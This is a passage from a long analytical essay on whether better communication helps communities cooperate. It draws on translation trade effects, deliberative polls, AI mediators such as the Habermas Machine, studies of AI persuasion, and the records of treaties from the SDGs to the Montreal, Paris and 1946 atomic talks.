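Translation offers a more direct test of the effects of language barriers. In 2014 the online marketplace eBay introduced its own machine translation system, starting with English and Spanish to help trade between the United States and Latin America. The system replaced Microsoft's Bing Translator, according to MIT News. Because eBay introduced it on a known date and for particular languages, economists could treat the change as a *natural experiment*, in which events rather than researchers alter one condition.

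In *Does machine translation affect international trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) found that the new system increased exports on the site by 10.9 per cent. An earlier version of the study put the increase at 17.5 per cent, so the size of the effect depends partly on the method. According to SciTechDaily, Erik Brynjolfsson compared the published figure to making the world 26 per cent smaller for trade in these goods.

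This is good evidence that people who do not share a language miss deals that would benefit them both. The estimate is probably lower than the full effect of a language barrier, because buyers already had a translator before the better one was introduced. Translation has also improved a great deal since 2014.

However, a buyer in Mexico and a seller in Ohio have little to overcome besides language. They trade only if both expect to gain, and the marketplace handles payment and complaints. They are like two towns that would both benefit from a low dam and only need to see the drawing. Two governments that disagree about who should cut pollution also have conflicting interests, and a better translation of their letters could simply make the disagreement clearer.

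### From players to communities

Better translation on eBay and messages in the games about shared danger both led people to cooperate more, as Gubrud would expect. In both cases, people already had something to gain from cooperating. Understanding did not lead players to cooperate when they wanted to let others pay, and in Hauser's game a majority needed binding votes to restrain these players.

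The experiments cannot measure the relative importance of the four obstacles in the real world, because the designers chose which obstacles to include. They also decided how much the players' interests would conflict when they set the rewards. None of these games tests whether a group has a well-defined preference, because the players chose between two options or picked an amount on a scale, which leaves little room for a voting cycle.

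Most players risked less than the price of a meal or a day's wages. Larger sums might make people more careful, as they did for the students with equal rewards, but the students with unequal rewards did no better playing for £18. Nobody knows whether this would hold for a country that stood to lose a major industry. Some communities also have goals they would not trade for any sum, and a game played for money cannot represent these.

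The games were also short. Milinski's players had ten rounds and knew which would be the last, so nobody could hold out for years for better terms. Fearon's theory predicts that long delays become more likely when a deal will last, and a game that ends in an hour cannot test this. On the other hand, real communities have time to build trust and learn from failure, while these players met only once.

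Players in the experiments also made their own choices and lived with the results, while communities usually act through leaders who may gain from a quarrel that harms their followers. The experimenters paid out exactly what they had promised, but states that make a deal have no such outsider to guarantee the terms.

The largest difference between these experiments and real communities is that the players did not choose their goal. Milinski's groups had to decide whether to pay to protect the climate, but nobody asked them whether it was worth protecting or what they would give up for it. Communities have to argue about those questions before they can cooperate.

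## Experiments in deliberation, with and without AI

Other researchers bring together people with opposing views about what to want, give them information and rules for discussion, and measure whether their opinions move closer. If people are divided mainly because they don't understand one another, such discussions should help a great deal.

### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll* to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had a good chance to consider it. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and give them a questionnaire. Participants then receive a briefing, checked by a committee of people with different views, that presents the best arguments on each side. They discuss the issues in small groups, led by moderators who don't share their opinions, and put questions to panels of rival experts. Finally,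 they answer the same questionnaire again in private. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus, so they have less reason to go along with the group.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A comparison group of 844 answered the same questions without being briefed or joining the discussions. On 26 of the proposals, most Democrats and most Republicans started on opposite sides, and at least 15 per cent of each party held the strongest possible view. The parties' average positions moved closer on 22 of these 26, while the comparison group hardly changed.

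The parties did not always meet in the middle. Republican support for taking fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while Democratic opposition rose from 58 to 75 per cent. On a plan to give every newborn a government-funded bond, Democrats moved most, and their support fell from 62 to 21 per cent. Members of each party also came to like the other party better, and their average rating of it rose from about 20 to between 33 and 35 on a scale from 0 to 100. In an earlier poll in Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics came to see each other as more trustworthy and more open to reason.

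Someone who starts at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, so some extreme answers would have softened anyway. The changes among the most extreme participants were still clear when measured against the comparison group, which allows for this. But participants had to give up a weekend, and more stubborn people may have stayed at home. Fishkin and colleagues report that some effects faded, although participants' voting intentions still differed sharply from the comparison group's more than a year later.

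The weekend combined reading, discussion and the company of strangers, so we cannot tell which mattered most. In earlier polls that separated them, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This fits the climate experiments, in which telling people the true level of public support had little effect on what they gave. If better communication brings people together, it seems to require hours of conversation under careful rules.

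### The Habermas Machine

A weekend like this is expensive, and only a few hundred people can take part. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities therefore built an AI mediator, the "Habermas Machine". They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works:

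1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the drafts that people will see.
4. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
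5. Each participant privately writes a criticism of the winner, and the system drafts revised statements that take the criticisms into account.
6. The participants rank the revised statements, then choose between the best of them and the earlier winner.

Many of the drafts put to a vote are nearly identical. Near-copies can distort the result of a Borda count, so Tessler and colleagues chose a voting rule that avoids this problem.

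To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human mediator's 44 per cent. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for popular statements, but they were not professionals. The machine also wrote longer statements, although people still agreed with its statements more after the researchers adjusted for length.

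The effect on division matters more here. Tessler and colleagues measured it by subtracting the percentage of a group in the minority on a question from the percentage in the majority. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Across three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants, the average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. In the first set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

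Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their groups became no less divided. But the AI may not have been essential, because opinions converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won. Gathering everyone's views and proposing a common statement may matter more than whether a person or an AI does it.

A mediator could also create agreement by siding with the majority. In divided groups, an average of 29 per cent of members were in the minority. By the researchers' measure, minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

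The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Groups again became less divided. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

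### Critics and successors

Participants can endorse a statement without believing all of it. Tessler and colleagues accept that some may have approved of a statement because it described their disagreement fairly. In a later paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), they define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it, and present it as a first step towards negotiating or deciding. This aim is modest but useful, because the two towns on the river could agree on a description of the dam and of each other's worries about it, and would then know what they had to bargain over.

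Critics have questioned whether a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, because he did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the designers' choice of target, training data and voting rule reflects a view of what deliberation is for. The designers could publish these choices and let participants reject the final statement, but participants could still approve only statements that the system had drafted.

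Another criticism of the Habermas Machine is that its users never met and only exchanged text with a computer. *Computation and Deliberation*, in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that deliberation depends on. The warmer feelings among people who met in Dallas give this some support. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system also does not inform people. It will combine five mistaken opinions into one mistaken statement unless someone adds the kind of briefing that a deliberative poll provides.

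Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would help run it. Those already sceptical of AI were especially reluctant. If they stay away, a group could agree more easily because some of the people who disagree are missing.

An AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save people a great deal of time, but they would not hear the other side's arguments themselves. Their representatives might agree to a deal that the people they represent, who have not changed their minds, would reject.

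### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Most of these participants had little reason to fear one another. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, describe trying similar methods during a war. Between April and July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, to bring together more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They divided the peacebuilders into three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel.

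Each group first held its own online dialogue. The first group had to begin without any sign of goodwill from the others, so the Israeli Jews, who belonged to the more powerful side, went first. Participants wrote anonymous answers to questions and voted on a sample of other people's answers, and an algorithm estimated how they would have voted on the rest. To find answers with support in every group, the organisers mainly scored each answer by its support in the group that liked it least, so an answer with 80 per cent support in all three groups beat one with 95 per cent in two and 60 per cent in the third. A language model combined the best answers into clear statements, which native speakers checked. The participants then voted on the statements, so the result did not depend on trusting the AI.

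In the first round, the Israeli Jews said they would not accept anyone justifying the attack of 7 October 2023. Reviewers from both sides worried that this would also forbid discussing why it had happened. They worked out that "justifying" the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining its causes was acceptable. This was failed communication in Gubrud's sense, and talking resolved it. The separate dialogues also showed each side that the other had set itself similar limits. Palestinians said they would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had already said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

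About 120 people joined the final dialogue, which was held in Hebrew, Arabic and English using Google Translate. They agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent support in every group, and all three groups ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first. Five messages to people in the region each had at least 84 per cent support. Support was highest, at 96 per cent or more, for the message recognising both peoples' right to self-determination, and lowest for the one calling for an end to the occupation and to the expansion of settlements.

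Konya and colleagues warn that people agree more easily on abstract statements than on concrete ones, so a method that searches for agreement will tend to find vague statements. Two people can both support self-determination and still disagree about where the border should run, who should control Jerusalem and whether refugees may return. The demand for a ceasefire and the release of hostages was more specific, and governments could have acted on it at once.

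The participants had also chosen to work for peace before the project began, so they were far from typical of either population. The project had no comparison group, so nobody knows how much they would have agreed on without AI. Konya and colleagues describe it as a case study. The language model's clearest contribution was speed, since it drafted in a few hours what negotiators in such sensitive talks can take months to write.

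### A lottery for the whole world

The Global Assembly of 2021 tried to bring together a sample of humanity. Its organisers drew 100 places by a lottery weighted by population. Local groups recruited several people near each place, and a second lottery chose 100 members who roughly matched the world's population in age, sex, education and attitudes to climate change. They met online and discussed, through interpreters, how humanity could deal with the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Their declaration called on governments to keep to the 2015 Paris climate agreement, recognise a healthy environment as a human right, and make severe destruction of nature a crime. They presented it at the United Nations climate talks in Glasgow that November, but it had no formal standing there, and governments had not promised to act on it.

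The Assembly shows that people with very different lives can agree on a text about a global goal. But it had only 100 members for nearly 8 billion people, so each member stood for about 80 million. A people of 8 million would have had roughly a one in ten chance of getting a member. Such a people might reasonably refuse to be bound by the result. A larger assembly would reduce this problem but not remove it.

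The members also gave up nothing by agreeing. They could call for deep cuts in emissions without closing a mine or losing an election. Similarly, a Republican in Dallas could change his mind about refugees without giving anything up. By contrast, Fishkin and colleagues note that American politicians who break with their party face pressure from its leaders and threats from activists to replace them at the next primary. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that 70 per cent of the people in a later online poll said they were willing to use less electricity, but they may not have followed through. In Tiede's experiments, far fewer people gave to charity than said they would.

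A legislature could give such an assembly more power by promising to vote on its proposals, but the promise would bind only one state. If many states made the same promise, their governments would still face a collective action problem. Deliberation might help by making voters angrier at a government that broke its word, though none of these experiments tested whether it does.

### When AI takes a side

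A mediator tries to find what people already share. The language models used as mediators can also argue for one side, and Gubrud expected AI to become a powerful means of persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with a non-political chat.

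| Human persuaders | Shift in ratings | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, were paid for about eight hours of research, and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by about 4 points.

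Most of the AI's lead came from speed. It sent almost 300 words at a time with hardly any delay, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a partner's claims were false.

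In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Giving money goes beyond a change in stated opinion, although the sum is tiny.

Most of the effect did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. A single conversation therefore does little in the long run, but people who use AI every day may have hundreds, and nobody has tested whether the effects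 add up. The participants were also paid to give a stranger their attention, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes.

In his argument with Gubrud, Hanson expected people to ignore truthful AI systems, but 48 per cent of participants who began by opposing a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. However, these participants had not asked for a system that would contradict them, and Hanson's point was that few people would. The user control that Gubrud wanted may not protect people who cannot recognise false claims, and the companies that build the systems can still decide which positions their models will argue for.

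Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive messages become when they are tailored to each person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two findings on this. Matz and colleagues found that messages fitted to a person's psychology were more persuasive, while earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. If facts matter more than tailoring, one system could persuade very different communities with much the same material.

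### Whether AI narrows the range of opinion

Persuasive AI could bring people together or drive them apart, depending on who hears which argument. Suppose two people rate a policy at 40 and 60 out of 100, and a conversation with an AI moves each of them 13 points, about the average immediate effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 6 if each is persuaded toward the other's view, but grows to 46 if each is persuaded further toward their own.

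| What they hear | Ratings afterwards | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both hear the case for the policy | 53 and 73 | 20 |
| Each hears the case for the other's side | 53 and 47 | 6 |
| Each hears the case for their own side | 27 and 73 | 46 |

In the first row the gap stays the same, but both people now support the policy. In practice the gap might shrink, because the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who began with a lower opinion of the proposal, perhaps partly because their opinions had more room to rise. A few widely used systems that favored the same positions could therefore narrow the range of opinion. The third row shows what might happen if people choose systems that agree with them.

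The Habermas Machine gives some evidence of narrowing without anyone intending it. In the British assembly, groups that never spoke to each other tended to move in the same direction on five of the nine questions. Tessler and colleagues checked whether the system's statements had leaned that way and found no clear link, though their estimate was too uncertain to exclude a small one. Participants may have found the same arguments convincing. But a slight bias that does little harm in a mediator used by five people could move everyone at once if most of a country, or negotiators from every country, used the same mediator.

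## The record of global goals and treaties

There are over 250,000 international treaties, but until recently nobody had pulled together the research on whether they work. Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Toronto, spent ten years reviewing that research with Mathieu Poirier and others, and they published the results in 2022. They searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*.

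In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect. Some may have done harm. Studies linked the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child to higher rates of child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to lower rates.

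These are averages, so a treaty can still work in a field where treaties have no measurable effect overall. The evidence is also limited. Researchers have never measured the effects of most treaties, and only 82 of the 224 studies were good enough to combine statistically.

Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial penalties or expulsion for members that break the rules, were associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. These findings fit Barrett's theory that a treaty lasts only if each member gains by keeping it. Trade treaties are unusually easy to enforce because a country can respond to a broken promise by raising its own tariffs against the offender. Retaliating in kind would not work against a country that mistreats its prisoners.

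But states may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply, so enforcement could be a sign of an easy problem as well as a cause of success. The same doubt applies to the team's finding that treaties had less effect when more countries negotiated them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

The timing of treaties' effects is more favourable to Gubrud's faith in communication. Studies found the largest effects around the time states signed a treaty, much smaller ones after ratification, and none after it came into force. Hoffman takes this to mean that treaties work more by changing what officials regard as normal behaviour than through the law. But governments may also sign when they have already begun to change course, in which case the talks would explain less of the effect.

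### States choose which treaties to join

Suppose ten countries sign a treaty to cut pollution because they already plan to cut it by 20 per cent, and ten others stay out because they plan no cuts. Five years later, pollution has fallen by 20 per cent in the member countries and has not fallen in the others. The treaty seems to have worked very well, but its members would have made the same cuts without it.

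von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, raised this problem about a rule of the International Monetary Fund. Earlier research had found that states that accepted the rule usually obeyed it, and she asked whether their commitment made them obey or whether they had accepted it because conditions at home already favoured it. In reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) argues that a treaty can do both at once, attracting states that are likely to comply and then holding them to it when they are tempted to stop.

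The bias can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Yonatan Lupu used countries' past decisions about treaties to estimate how likely each was to join a new one, a method political scientists had developed to place members of the US Congress by their votes. According to Washington Monthly, he found that human rights treaties do not cause abuses, but that states that commit more abuses are more likely to join them. A repressive government may want the diplomatic credit and expect no penalty for breaking its word. This pattern could explain some of the harm that the studies attributed to the convention on children's rights. The convention is especially hard to assess because every member of the United Nations except the United States has joined it, leaving almost no other countries for comparison.

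Understanding why a particular agreement held or failed requires looking at how states made it and what they did afterwards, because averages and statistical corrections cannot show the reason.

### Seventeen goals and 169 targets

The Sustainable Development Goals are the broadest list of aims that humanity has agreed on. All 193 members of the United Nations adopted them in 2015 and set a 2030 deadline for most of them. The goals cover poverty, hunger, health, education, gender equality, clean water, energy, economic growth, climate, the oceans and peace, among other things.

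The Sustainable Development Goals replaced the eight Millennium Development Goals, which a small group of officials had largely drafted. Early in the discussions of a successor, one expert proposed ten goals, and an architect of the original eight thought that was too many. By early 2012 the average proposal had twelve or more. At a summit in Rio de Janeiro that June, states promised that the new goals would be concise and few, then handed the drafting to a working group of governments. As Chasek explains in *Negotiation of the Sustainable Development Goals*, the group had 30 seats but was open to all governments. It met 13 times between March 2013 and July 2014.

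By May 2014, delegates negotiating the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) were considering 16 "focus areas", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–9 May 2014* (2014). *Conflict zones in the SDG negotiations* (Sengupta, Muchhala and Alas, 2014) reports that states were still arguing about the goal on peace and justice and the introduction to the list of goals when the deadline of 18 July passed. They talked through the night and, the next day, after nearly three more hours of speeches for and against, adopted 17 goals and 169 targets by acclamation and gave the chairmen a standing ovation. Most delegations were not completely satisfied, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–19 July 2014* (2014).

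The rules of the talks probably explain much of this growth. No goal was binding or came with a budget, so adding a target pleased whoever had proposed it and committed everyone else to little. Removing one would have antagonized whoever had proposed it. Poorer countries also wanted a record of the help they expected from richer ones, and 62 of the targets concern money, technology and other means of reaching the rest.

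Such a list lets communities agree without a common preference, but it does not give them one. Communities A, B and C could all have signed a list that praised fast development, slow development and a halt, as long as they did not have to rank the three. The goals call for economic growth as well as protection of the climate, seas and forests, and give no rule for choosing when these conflict.

Governments have chosen for themselves which of the Sustainable Development Goals to pursue. In 2022 a team of 61 scholars published an assessment of more than 3,000 studies of the goals' political effects. They found that the goals had mostly changed how officials, companies and campaigners talk, with little sign that governments had moved money or passed stricter laws because of them. Governments tended to pursue the goals that supported what they were already doing, and rich and poor countries alike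 put social and economic goals ahead of environmental ones. Paraguay's development plan for 2030 dates from 2014, a year before the goals, and the government never merged the two. The assessment's evidence ends in April 2021 and comes mainly from publications in English, but it covers far more countries and policies than any single case study could.

Of the 139 Sustainable Development Goal targets with enough data to show a trend, 36 per cent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are moving too slowly, and 15 per cent are worse than in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a research network that promotes the goals, applies a stricter test and projects that the world will achieve only 16 per cent of the targets by the deadline, as reported in Daily Tribune's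 *Despite geopolitical headwinds and slow progress, global commitment to SDGs holds strong* (2026). At current rates the world will miss all 17 goals, according to SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026).

Nearly a billion people have gained safe drinking water since 2015, and new HIV infections have fallen by about a third. Many countries were already improving, so some of this would have happened without the Sustainable Development Goals, but there is no way to observe how much. The clearest change is in measurement. Half of the indicators had no data ten years ago, and almost all have data now. Governments can now see one another's progress much better, yet official aid to poorer countries fell by a record 23 per cent in 2025.

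### The United States rejects the goals

On 4 March 2025 the United States opposed a UN General Assembly resolution to create an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence because the text reaffirmed the Sustainable Development Goals. The American diplomat Edward Heartney told the Assembly that his country "rejects and denounces" the goals and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course (Besheer, 2025, *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena*).

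Heartney argued that the goals used neutral language to advance "soft global governance" at the expense of American sovereignty, and that voters had rejected them by electing Donald Trump. The United States helped adopt the goals under Barack Obama, ignored them in Trump's first term and supported them again under Joe Biden, according to Global News' *U.S. rejects 2030 UN goals on ending poverty, tackling climate change*. Any goal meant to last for decades has to survive such changes in who speaks for a community.

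Later that year American diplomats proposed that several UN disarmament resolutions refer to "achieving global prosperity" instead of achieving the goals. The United States' *Explanation of vote* regrets that the drafters refused an aim that "could have united us all". That aim probably could have, because it commits no one to anything in particular. Each side understood what the other's wording would commit it to, so this looks more like a conflict over authority and values than a misunderstanding. The rejection has also remained unusual. All but three UN members have presented at least one voluntary review of their progress, according to Lafortune and Sachs, who lead the SDSN, though a review is an easy way to show support.

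### The Pact for the Future

The Sustainable Development Goals expire in 2030. The nearest thing to an agreed aim beyond that date is the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 together with a Declaration on Future Generations. The pact lists 56 actions on development, peace, technology, young people and the reform of global institutions. In the declaration, governments promise to consider the needs and interests of people not yet born.

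On the day the General Assembly was due to adopt the Pact for the Future, Russia proposed an amendment to keep the United Nations out of matters within each state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved not to consider the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote. Argentina dissociated itself from the text.

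The declaration calls for governments to use better forecasts and to think about their descendants, which people who want entirely different societies can all accept, but it does not choose between possible futures. It also gives those descendants no vote and no means of enforcement. Governments have since set up new UN bodies on AI under an annex to the pact. The pact also promised to reform the Security Council, but all five permanent members still have their vetoes. The United States now dissociates itself from some UN texts that mention the pact, and insists that the pact creates no legal obligations. States are due to review the pact and the declaration in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028.

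### Ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had a much narrower aim, to cut the use of chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. These included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. The first members agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to phase them out completely and added other chemicals to the treaty. Every UN member has since joined, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of the substances the treaty controls, according to *Lessons for COP30*. Scientists who report to the United Nations expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

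The estimated benefits far exceeded the costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency made these estimates for the United States in 1988, in billions of dollars. Most of the benefit would come from preventing skin cancers over more than a century.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the treaty | 3,575 | 21 |
| The US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 |

Ozone was hardly a collective action problem for the United States, the richest country, because it would have gained about 65 times what it paid even if no other country had acted. In the earlier example of a pollution treaty, a country that acted alone paid 10 for a benefit of 3. The ozone estimate depends heavily on how one values lives saved far in the future, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten.

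Substitutes also helped. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to be able to sell replacements. In March 1988, days after a panel of scientists confirmed that the ozone layer was thinning, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, though it had questioned the case for tighter controls only weeks before. This reversal is some of the better evidence that information can settle a dispute, but DuPont might have taken longer to accept the science if it had had no replacements to sell.

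Conflicting interests were the main obstacle for poorer countries. China and India wanted cheap refrigerators for their people, had done little to cause the damage, and did not join the Montreal Protocol at first. In 1990 its members created a fund to cover the extra costs of poorer countries, which already had ten more years than rich ones to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the money mattered, but the treaty's ban on trade in CFCs with non-members was also beginning to take effect. It is hard to know how much the ban contributed, because it no longer applied to countries once they joined.

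Members could also detect violations from a distance. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

### Carbon

The Paris Agreement of 2015 combines a common target with plans that each country writes for itself. Members aim to hold global warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each must submit a more ambitious plan every five years but has no legal duty to achieve it. A committee of experts reviews compliance but cannot impose penalties.

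Negotiators chose this design after trying a stricter one. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was going to miss its target. In the last hours of the Paris talks, American lawyers noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, instead of "should" as they had expected. "Shall" would have created a legal duty, which the US Senate would almost certainly have refused to approve. Officials changed the word and called it a technical correction, though every delegation that cared about the issue understood the difference.

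When states adopted the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by the end of the century. In November 2025 the United Nations Environment Programme forecast 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if every country carried out its climate plan. Much of this progress comes from cheaper solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, and researchers cannot easily say how much the agreement helped lower their prices. Global temperatures in 2025 were 1.43°C above pre-industrial levels, and emissions reached another record, according to the United Nations. The United States left the agreement for a second time in January 2026.

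A collective action problem would explain the gap between the target and the sum of the plans. But many governments have resisted every proposal to bind them, which better fits Fearon's view that states disagree about the terms. Oil exporters would lose their main income, and India does not accept that it should pay as much for a given cut as countries that grew rich by burning coal. The misjudgements that the climate surveys found may add to the problem, though correcting them has done little so far.

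Ozone and carbon invite comparison because both treaties protect the atmosphere and nearly every state joined both. They differ in at least five ways.

| | Montreal Protocol | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the damage | A few groups of chemicals | Burning fuel, farming and much of industry |
| Substitutes at the time | Close to market | Expensive or missing for many uses |
| Obligations | Set cuts, with more time for poorer countries | Each country chooses its own |
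| Trade measures | Ban on trade in the chemicals with non-members | None |
| Payments | A fund for agreed extra costs | General promises of finance |

Comparing two cases that differ in five ways can't show which difference decided the result. The ozone treaty may have succeeded because the trade ban enforced it, or because substitutes for CFCs made the problem easy to solve. The differences may also be linked. States may have accepted the ban because they knew that giving up CFCs would be cheap, in which case copying the ban would do little for the climate. In January 2026 the European Union began applying a similar measure, a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement. Its effect on other countries' climate policies should give better evidence than another comparison with the 1987 ozone treaty.

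### The bomb

In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. It was then the only country with atomic weapons and had about nine. A group of officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors alone could not prevent cheating, because a plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make it for bombs. They proposed that an international authority own or manage the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. If a state seized one, the others would have a clear warning.

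The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a rival proposal, and the two sides never resolved three differences.

Baruch and Gromyko disagreed about whether control or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working, which would have left the Soviet Union open to inspectors while its rival still had the bomb. Gromyko wanted a treaty that banned the weapons first, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months. That would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what was happening in Soviet laboratories.

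The international authority would have been able to inspect Soviet mines, factories and territory. Soviet leaders regarded this as spying. The country was poor and badly damaged by the war, and secrecy kept its rivals from knowing how weak it was. Fearon's theory explains why a state in this position would refuse even an honest inspector.

Baruch insisted that no state should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union could expect to lose most votes there, so without the veto its opponents would have decided whether to punish it. Acheson thought the demand was a mistake because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the voting rules were.

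In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Both governments said they wanted a world without atomic weapons. Each also understood the other's proposal well enough to see the risks of accepting it, and neither could convincingly promise not to exploit them. The failure was therefore mainly one of enforcement, an example of Fearon's commitment problem. Some historians give more weight to distrust that better diplomacy might have reduced. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, which probably made agreement harder.

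Events after 1946 offer a rough check on this reading. In 1972 the same two states agreed to limit their long-range missiles and their defences against such missiles. By then each had satellites that could count the other's launchers, so neither had to admit inspectors. This suggests that inspection had been a real obstacle and not just an excuse. But by 1972 both sides had thousands of warheads, so a little cheating would no longer have decided a war. They also had to give up much less, since each kept enough weapons to destroy the other.

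It is also possible that neither side expected a deal in 1946. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and Truman did not intend to give up American weapons until he was sure nobody else could make them. If neither side expected a deal, the transcripts record an argument over terms that would have made no difference, and could mislead researchers in much the way Fearon warned about.

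## The record of attempts to agree on AI

Unlike the atomic talks of 1946, talks about AI have mostly started from general principles, which are much easier to accept than detailed plans. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 sets of guidelines from governments, companies and other organisations. Of these, 73 mentioned transparency, and more than half mentioned each of fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy.

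These words had different meanings in different guidelines. Fairness meant removing bias from data in some, and sharing the benefits of AI or protecting jobs in others. The guidelines shared a list of reasons but would probably have led to different decisions in many cases, whereas Sunstein's judges could decide a case together without agreeing on the reasons.

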